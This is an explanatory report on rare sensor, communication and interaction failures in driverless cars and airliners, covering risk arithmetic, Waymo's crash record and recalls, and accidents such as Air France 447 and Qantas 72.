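# Rare sensor, communication and interaction failures in automated driving and aviation

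## What counts as a rare failure in automated driving and flight?

Automated driving and flight use sensors and software to do work that people once did, such as steering, braking, holding a course and keeping clear of traffic. They work well nearly all the time. Airliners have flown on autopilot for decades, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The danger that remains hard to judge comes from rare events: an instrument stops working, a radio link drops, or two vehicles each make a reasonable move but the combination causes a crash or a standstill.

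Engineers call such events tail events, after the tail of a probability distribution, the thin end where rare outcomes lie. A tail event is so rare that it seldom appears in ordinary operation or testing, yet harmful enough to matter to the total risk. A flat tyre doesn't qualify because it is too common, nor does a pigeon on the bonnet, which is unusual but harmless.

How rare an event looks depends on how much driving is considered. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its 3,000 driverless taxis cover more than four million miles a week. An event that happens once in ten million miles would happen to a person who drives 12,000 miles a year about once in 800 years, but to Waymo's fleet every two or three weeks.

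### How a driverless car works

A driverless car's cameras record colour and shape, its lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and its radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. A satellite receiver, wheel sensors and motion sensors help locate the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order in which software turns these readings into movement. Localisation estimates where the car is by comparing the readings with a stored map. Perception finds and classifies objects, marks the surface the car can drive on, and estimates how fast everything nearby is moving. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, and control converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

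An early mistake can cause errors in later stages. If perception misclassifies a pedestrian as a signpost, prediction will forecast that the object stays still, and planning may route the car too close to the pedestrian.

Many developers now train these stages together as one neural network, an approach they call end-to-end. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), explains that such systems keep their internal structure, and that the term refers to training every part around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's cars are an example. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and another, a model trained on images and language, that interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both to predict what others will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate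 layer of onboard software checks. It therefore still makes sense to ask whether a failure began in perception or in planning, though the answer may be harder to find in a jointly trained network.

In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer questions from the car's software without steering continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software sends a question about which lane the cones close, and an agent with live camera views and a three-dimensional picture of the scene replies. The software treats the reply as advice and can reject it or stop the car instead. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars, and puts the typical one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight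 on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the same arrangement, but relies on the company's own blog post and its letter to a senator.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026), an engineer who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, disputes the emphasis on who is driving. Koopman argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers of some sort and that the safety of the car and the remote assistant should be judged together. This view is more useful for rare failures, whatever the assistants are called, because a car that needs an answer and cannot get one has lost part of its driving system, even if everything on board works.

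### How an aircraft works

An airliner has a similar chain with more people in it. Air-data sensors, mostly small probes on the outside of the fuselage, measure air pressure, and computers calculate airspeed and altitude from it. Satellite navigation supplies position and time. The autopilot compares these values with the planned route and moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft on it, while pilots supervise. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by giving instructions, mostly over voice radio. They depend on each aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude.

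A newer broadcast system, ADS-B, supplements the radar. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the US accident investigation board, distinguishes ADS-B Out from ADS-B In. ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's own satellite-derived position at least once a second, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft. The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but had not required ADS-B In when Wagner spoke in January 2026. An aircraft may therefore broadcast its position to a nearby aircraft that cannot receive it.

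If pilots and controllers both miss a conflict, the last safety net is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft that have a working transponder. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the parts of the current version, TCAS II, in its guidance document *AC 20-151B*. They include the transponder, antennas, a processor, and displays for traffic and advice. A traffic advisory warns of a possible threat, and pilots learn not to manoeuvre on it alone. A resolution advisory tells them to change or hold their vertical speed, and they learn to obey it at once. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues report in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that a resolution advisory usually comes 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. A typical one calls for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which the system can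 later increase to 2,500. At the same time, the equipment sends a coordination message to nearby aircraft so that two aircraft in conflict do not both climb.

ACAS X is the family of systems that succeeds TCAS. Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of advice as TCAS, but its designers derived the logic differently, and it uses ADS-B In as well as transponder replies. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is still in development. Researchers compare such systems by the probability of a near mid-air collision, which they define as two aircraft coming closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Aircraft that pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically do not count.

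A drone with a remote pilot also has a command link, a radio or satellite connection that carries instructions up to the aircraft and its position, video and instrument readings down. When the link drops, the drone relies only on its autopilot and whatever procedure its operators stored there.

### Three kinds of failure

These two sketches suggest a simple way to sort tail events, by what goes wrong first.

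A lidar sensor may stop sending data as a car enters a junction, or it may keep sending plausible but wrong readings. The first failure is usually easier to handle because software can detect that the data has stopped.

A communication failure cuts the vehicle off from people or computers it depends on, though its sensors still work. Suppose the car at the construction site sends its question about the cones and gets no reply over the mobile network. It can still detect the cones as well as before, but it has no answer about the lane.

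An interaction failure can occur even when every part works and every message arrives. For example, two driverless cars meet on a street with parked vehicles on both sides, and each waits for the other to pass while a queue builds behind them. An aviation equivalent would be two aircraft that both climb to avoid each other, which the coordination message in TCAS exists to prevent. Inspecting either vehicle would reveal no defect because the failure comes from how the two behave together.

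A severe thunderstorm over a city can cause sensor, communication and interaction failures at the same time. Rain can scatter the lidar's pulses and blur the cameras, a power cut can shut down the mobile masts, and human drivers may brake, swerve and stop in places where they normally would not. Above the city, ice can block an airspeed probe while pilots turn to avoid the storm and crowd into the same clear air. Multiplying the small probabilities of these failures as if they were independent gives a far too low estimate of the chance that they happen together, because the storm contributes to all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

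### Broken parts and unforeseen situations

European law makes a second distinction, independent of the first, between hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of a component's or system's intended behaviour because of a fault. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions. Operational safety covers hazards that arise with no fault in the system, such as a missed detection, fog, low sun, or a foreseeable mistake by a passenger or another road user.

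A hazard can arise without any equipment fault. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but the lanes beside it are clear. Every sensor reports the scene correctly, yet a planner that checks only for free space would drive past the flames. Waymo says its image-and-language model can handle this case by prompting the car to turn round or take another route, which may well be true. The problem is hard because a spare lidar would not have helped. Extra equipment protects against equipment failure but does little when the software lacks the right response to correct sensor data.

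A manufacturer can estimate how often a sensor breaks by running a thousand identical ones on a test bench, but nobody has a list of the situations that designers failed to imagine from which to make a similar estimate. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem: the range of possible driving situations is effectively unbounded, so engineers cannot write a rule for each. They add that learning from human driving reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the rarest situations are sparse in the training data too.

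Aviation uses the words slightly differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, counts as a failure any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. It uses "error" only for mistakes by crews, maintenance staff or developers. If an engineer leaves a situation out of a specification, that is a development error in aviation, and the Commission would call the result in a road vehicle a functional insufficiency.

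Designers can reduce the number of unexpected situations a system encounters by limiting where and when it runs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic. A robotaxi whose domain excludes snow should not start a trip in a blizzard. But conditions can change during a trip, and sudden fog may put a moving car outside its domain. The car then needs a way to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop.

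### How rare is rare enough?

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a probability limit for each class. Each limit applies to the average probability per flight hour over the whole life of all aircraft of a type.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
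| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

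The last figure has a surprisingly rough origin. In the 1960s the British authorities who were certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all system causes together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred different catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

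10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour thus applies to each condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 75 million hours, a single condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times, which fits the FAA's wording that nobody should anticipate such an event. A hundred conditions, all at the limit, would be expected to cause seven or eight disasters. This is one good reason to accept the FAA's warning that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

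Besides meeting the billion-hour figure, a design must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Some hazards fall outside the calculation. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, and its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts, which would seem to exclude intentional jamming of satellite signals. The billion-hour figure fits equipment failures best and does not measure how often two working aircraft collide.

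Road traffic has no equally settled figure. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules for automated driving that require performance matching or exceeding that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement in the draft. The European Commission also uses a comparison, defining unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Comparison with human drivers is easy to defend in public, but it is weakest for rare events. Ordinary crash statistics give a fair idea of how often people run into the car in front, but much less idea of how well a competent driver copes with a burning vehicle.

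### Simulators, scenarios and disturbances

A single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers therefore do much of their search for rare failures in a simulator, a program that imitates the vehicle, its surroundings and the passage of time. They use it to run the system under test, which may be a driving system, autopilot or collision-avoidance logic. Some simulators produce only positions and speeds, while others, including Waymo's, also generate synthetic camera and lidar data for the perception system to process.

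A scenario is the situation that a test plays out. The Commission divides scenarios into nominal scenarios, which involve everyday traffic; critical scenarios, which involve conditions such as heavy rain or lost connectivity; and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks. A scenario can end in many ways, as when two airliners approach each other at the same height.

The outcome of a simulation often depends on a disturbance, which is anything uncertain that the simulator can vary, such as noise in a sensor reading, a lost message, a gust, or another driver's sudden move. In a simulated encounter between two aircraft, the program might first draw a small error in the measured position of the other aircraft. The collision-avoidance logic receives the distorted reading and issues its advice. The program then draws a delay before the pilot reacts, moves both aircraft forward a step, and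 repeats the cycle until they have passed each other or come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers can replay exactly the same encounter by reusing the seed, the number that started the random draws. Lee and colleagues point out that undirected sampling is a very inefficient way to find near mid-air collisions, because they are so rare and there are so many possible encounters.

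## Do rare failures really account for most of the risk?

Whether rare failures account for most of the risk depends on how the total risk from rare events compares with the total from common ones, and slightly different numbers can reverse the answer. People who build automated vehicles often say that everyday driving is nearly solved. They may be right that most of the remaining danger lies in events that hardly ever happen, but that conclusion depends on the numbers used.

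### Adding up the risk

Risk here means the harm to expect per mile or per flight hour. To calculate it, an analyst lists the types of event that can go wrong, multiplies the rate of each type by the average harm it does, and adds up the products:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Each p is a rate, such as events per million miles, and each h is an average harm, measured on a single scale that covers both bruises and deaths.

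Suppose a fleet has five common types of crash, each of which happens twice per million miles and causes one unit of harm. Together they cause 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 units per million miles. Suppose it also has 5,000 rare types, each of which happens once per billion miles and causes ten units. Each rare type adds only 0.01 units per million miles, too little to justify much engineering work on its own, but together they add 5,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 50 units. The rare types therefore account for five-sixths of the harm, although they make up only a third of the crashes.

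With 500 rare types instead of 5,000, the tail contributes 5 units and the common crashes account for two-thirds of the risk. The result is the same with all 5,000 types if the car usually brakes early enough to cut the harm of each accident to one unit. A single strange accident is therefore weak evidence about the tail's total risk, which depends on how many rare types exist, including the many that have not happened yet.

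### Koopman's heavy tail

The best-known version of the argument is Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers commonly test a vehicle by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem, and driving on. How much this improves safety depends on how the failures are distributed across types.

The imaginary fleet above has five rare events per million miles. If these came from only 50 types, each type would turn up about ten times in 100 million miles, and the developers would have met and fixed practically all of them. If they came from 5,000 types, each type would have about a 10% chance of turning up in that distance, and the developers would meet some 480 of them. Even with perfect fixes, the tail's contribution would fall only from 50 units to about 45, and another 100 million miles would bring it to 41. The ceiling in Koopman's title is the level of safety at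 which finding and fixing failures one type at a time practically stalls. Koopman concludes that a car must also recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe without a response designed for that situation.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the types of failure as separate, and in practice they overlap. A fix for cones in an odd pattern may also work for barrels, and a neural network may handle scenes that nobody tested. Slowing down when the system's confidence is low reduces the harm from many types at once. But the simple model also leaves out fixes that cause new failures, as one of Waymo's software changes clearly did.

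### Estimating what has not happened yet

A log of past incidents lets us estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of incidents whose type appears exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 30 of 200 logged incidents are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 30/200, or 15%.

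If we remove one incident from the log of 200 and none of the other 199 shares its type, that type would have been new to anyone who had seen only the rest. This is true of 30 of the 200 incidents. The next incident should therefore have about a 15% chance of being a type not yet in the log, give or take several percentage points because the log is so short.

If the 200 incidents took 20 million miles to collect, an incident occurs every 100,000 miles on average, and a new type appears about every 670,000. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would then encounter about six new types a week.

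The estimate depends heavily on how incidents are sorted into types. If the types are as broad as "rear-end", "intersection" or "pedestrian", there will soon be none seen only once, but if they also specify the weather, the road layout and the colour of the cones, every type will be seen only once. The estimate also ignores harm, so the 15% could consist of scraped bumpers. It is most useful as a warning that the fleet is still encountering rare types for the first time, which is the case if the share of new types stays level as the log grows.

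### How many miles would settle it?

The obvious alternative is to drive many miles and count the failures. If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, or about 3, so after N miles without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/N.

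In recent years the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has reported about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. If one death occurred, it would need almost 400 million miles. To show that it is ten times safer than the average driver, it would need 2.5 billion miles without a death.

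Showing from flight records that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is met would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to log them. Simulation can estimate such small probabilities faster, but no airline's flight record can confirm the figure directly.

Even these distances are optimistic, because the formula assumes the system stays the same. Driverless cars get new software every few weeks or months, so a billion miles on last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's.

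### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most complete road record of any driverless fleet and publishes an ongoing comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
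| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires operators to file. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because roughly one in three injury crashes is not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the human rates for those are probably somewhat too low.

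The percentages in the last row imply only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could still be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% because of chance, and even the low end is a large improvement. There is less evidence on deaths, because only about three would be expected in 271 million miles at the national rate.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also notes that it cannot adjust for the time of day, that none of its cities gets much snow, and that its benchmark leaves out freeways. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

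The table counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Reporters at the newsletter *Understanding AI* read Waymo's accounts of 45 of its worst crashes from February to August 2025. In 24 of them the Waymo was standing still, and in another seven a vehicle hit it from behind. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used insurance claims, which follow legal liability. They found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers, though Waymo had only two such claims. Both analyses suggest that other people cause most of the serious crashes. Legal fault is an incomplete guide, however, because a car that stops where nobody expects it can contribute to a crash without breaking any rule.

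Waymo's breakdown by crash type gives more direct evidence about rare failures. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 169 expected for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, so the largest group of Waymo's remaining injury crashes is one of the most common types of crash. Some of them may have begun with something unusual, such as a needless stop, that isn't recorded in the "front-to-rear" category.

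### What surfaced after 100 million miles

Several failures appeared only after Waymo had driven a very long way. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the company's total driverless mileage through September 2025. On September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm, the sign that tells other traffic to wait while children cross.

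Waymo gave the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and start moving again. Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

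The cars began to do this within weeks of a software update. Nearly all of the 127 million miles driven before it was found came from older software, so they can't show how often the new software does it.

In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

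At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin one morning in January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. An engineer would have to decide whether the identical outcome is enough to class this as the same type of failure as the September case.

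The next of these recalls came in June 2026, a month after one over flooded lanes, and concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Six times in April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company changed those priorities, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

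By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere.

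Waymo filed two recalls later that month. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and had no finished remedy when Waymo announced it. The second concerns hand signals, and Waymo had completed its update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that followed when a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers, working from the filings, puts both recalls at 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record mentions a report that gives 3,871, which is the number from the June filing.

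Waymo said earlier in 2026 that its fleet was driving four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven closed-lane incidents in that distance is about one per two million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one such incident about every 170 years. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, since much of the fleet's driving is on city streets.

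Every experienced driver has met a school bus, a row of cones and an officer waving traffic through, but the way the software handled these situations was rare. In the first school-bus failure and some of the construction-zone entries, it prioritized a reasonable aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way, over a more important one. A list of strange objects on the road would not have helped anyone find this problem.

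The incidents also came in batches, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same judgement when they meet the same closed lane, whereas human drivers would each judge it separately. This undermines the 3/N rule, which assumes independent failures, and raises the possible harm from a single rare cause. Almost none of this shows in the crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane recalls and its human benchmark doesn't cover freeways.

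### What kills airline passengers

Airlines have a longer record and far fewer crashes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, singles out five kinds of accident as the greatest risks:

- loss of control in flight;
- controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground;
- mid-air collision;
- runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the runway;
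- runway incursion, in which something is on the runway that should not be there.

Loss of control killed the most people in Boeing's tally of jet accidents for the ten years to 2023.

ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, with 296 deaths. Two of those accidents caused 241 of the deaths. In South Korea, a Jeju Air jet landed on its belly after a bird strike, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people. In Brazil, a Voepass turboprop went out of control in icing conditions, killing all 62 people on board. A single crash in Nepal caused all 72 deaths that ICAO recorded for 2023.

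The pattern is different for injuries. The NTSB found in 2021 that turbulence was involved in more than a third of US airline accidents over a ten-year period. Most of these turbulence accidents seriously injured at least one person but left the aircraft undamaged.

Airline deaths therefore come overwhelmingly from rare events, but these events fall into familiar categories that safety officials have worked on for decades. They differ in the chains of causes that lead to them. Bird strikes are common, belly landings happen more often than disasters, and the structure beyond the runway had been there for years.

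### Which harms come from the tail

Frequent, well-understood events cause most dents and minor injuries, both in Waymo's data and in airline cabins. Rare failures don't account for most deaths on roads where people drive, either. Alcohol and speeding, which are both common, each play a part in around three in ten US road deaths.

Three serious crashes are too few to show whether rare failures account for most deaths in driverless cars. But there is good reason to expect their share of the risk to grow as automation prevents common crashes, even if rare failures become no more dangerous. If common crashes cause ten units of harm and rare failures cause five, the rare ones account for a third of the risk. Eliminating drunk driving and speeding might remove nine of the ten common units. Rare failures would then account for five of the remaining six units.

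The claim is strongest for harm that happens all at once, such as the loss of an airliner or a mistake that a whole fleet makes at about the same time. Years of good results may not make such an event much less likely.

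## How do sensors fail, and why do extra sensors not remove the risk?

The most dangerous sensor faults produce believable readings. Airliners carry three copies of their most important sensors to deal with such faults, and many driverless cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Both arrangements prevent many accidents, but they work only if the sensors fail independently and the software picks the right reading when they disagree.

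### How a reading goes wrong

| Fault | What the computer receives | How easily software can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Easily, with a timer |
| Late data | A correct reading of an earlier moment | Easily if readings carry a reliable time stamp, otherwise with difficulty |
| Frozen value | The same number again and again | With difficulty when the true value is steady |
| Steady bias | Readings that rise and fall normally but are always off by the same amount | Hardly at all without another sensor |
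| Spikes | Brief false values among true ones | Usually easily, unless they come in an awkward rhythm |
| Blockage | A measurement of the ice or mud instead of the air or road | Sometimes, if the reading changes abruptly |
| Corrupted memory | A correct reading that changes after it arrives | Easily with error-detecting codes, otherwise with difficulty |

The simplest checks use readings from only one sensor. Software can reject an airspeed of 2,000 knots as impossible, or a jump of 200 knots in a tenth of a second. Neither check catches an altimeter that always reads 100 feet too low, because its readings still change as they should. A small altimeter error of this kind played a part in the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025.

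A frozen sensor reading is hard to notice while the true value stays the same. An airliner in level cruise may hold the same speed for an hour, so a frozen airspeed reading looks right until the aircraft slows down. In a car, a camera that keeps sending its last image may still show an empty crossing after a pedestrian has stepped onto it. Readings from most working sensors fluctuate slightly, so software can flag an exactly repeated value as suspect.

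Late data does more harm the faster the vehicle moves. At 67 mph a car covers six metres in 200 milliseconds. If lidar data arrives that late without a correct time stamp, the planner will place a stopped lorry six metres farther away than it is.

### Voting among three sensors

When two sensors disagree, the mismatch shows that there is a fault but not which sensor has it. With three sensors, software can take the middle value. If three airspeed readings are 272, 274 and 97 knots, the middle value is 272 and the false reading has no effect, whereas an average would give 214.

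Comparing three sensors fails when two of them go wrong in the same way. Suppose the sensors read 97, 101 and 272 knots, and only 272 is correct. A program that takes the middle value will use 101, and one that discards the odd one out will discard the correct reading. A similar failure occurred in November 2014 on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, froze in place. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the flight computers rejected the third, which was working, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

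The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) proposed an updated flight-control computer for the A320 family to prevent this protection from activating falsely, which could pitch the nose down continuously.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. It had three pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers work out the aircraft's speed by subtracting the pressure of the still air around it from this reading. Each probe had its own heating and fed a separate computer.

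The probe heating worked, but ice blocked the probes because the aircraft flew into more crystals than they could melt and drain. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two, but until then it distorts the altitude and wind readings as well as the airspeed. In a worked example for this type of aircraft, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, the indicated altitude drops by 300 feet, and a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind.

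The A330's flight computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law, a simpler set of control rules that no longer stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A sudden fall of more than 30 knots in the chosen speed also triggers the switch to alternate law.

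At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet while losing speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped because the airspeed readings had become invalid, even though the stall had deepened and the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

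The voting software worked as intended when it rejected the unreliable speeds. But all three probes were in the same cloud, so there was no reliable one left to use. A crew can fly safely without airspeed for a few minutes by holding a known nose angle and engine power, but this crew did not do so. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says that the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, listed both the inconsistent airspeeds and the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft in its findings. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, the bureau's director put more weight on the crew's loss of situation awareness.

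A French lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris appeals court overturned the acquittal in May 2026, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them solely culpable. The court imposed the maximum fine, €225,000.

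### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France crash, the voting on another A330 failed to reject false data from a single faulty unit. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. One of its three air data inertial reference units, the computers that process readings from the probes and motion sensors, began sending brief false values for every measurement. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, found that the unit marked its false air data as valid. It was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.

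The flight computers compared three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the other values, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could pass the check and reach the flight controls.

Two minutes after the fault began, the computers pitched the nose down. Their command lasted less than two seconds, but almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again, more gently, less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

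Peer reviews, safety assessments and simulations did not find the flaw while Airbus was developing the system in 1991 and 1992. This was the only time it had affected a flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, and this rate is within the limit for that class, which is one event in ten million hours. A design can therefore meet the numerical limit and still contain a mistake that engineers would have corrected at once if they had known about it. Airbus has since redesigned the check.

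The investigators never established what triggered the unit's fault. They judged it unlikely that a software bug, vibration or radio interference was the cause, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The same unit had malfunctioned in 2006, and another did so in December 2008, for a total of three known cases in 128 million hours of operation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

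Boeing gave the 737 MAX two angle-of-attack sensors, but a new automatic function, MCAS, used only one at a time. MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some rare conditions. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the aircraft's two flight-control computers took turns controlling its pitch. Each had access to the other's data, but the design did not let it use that data.

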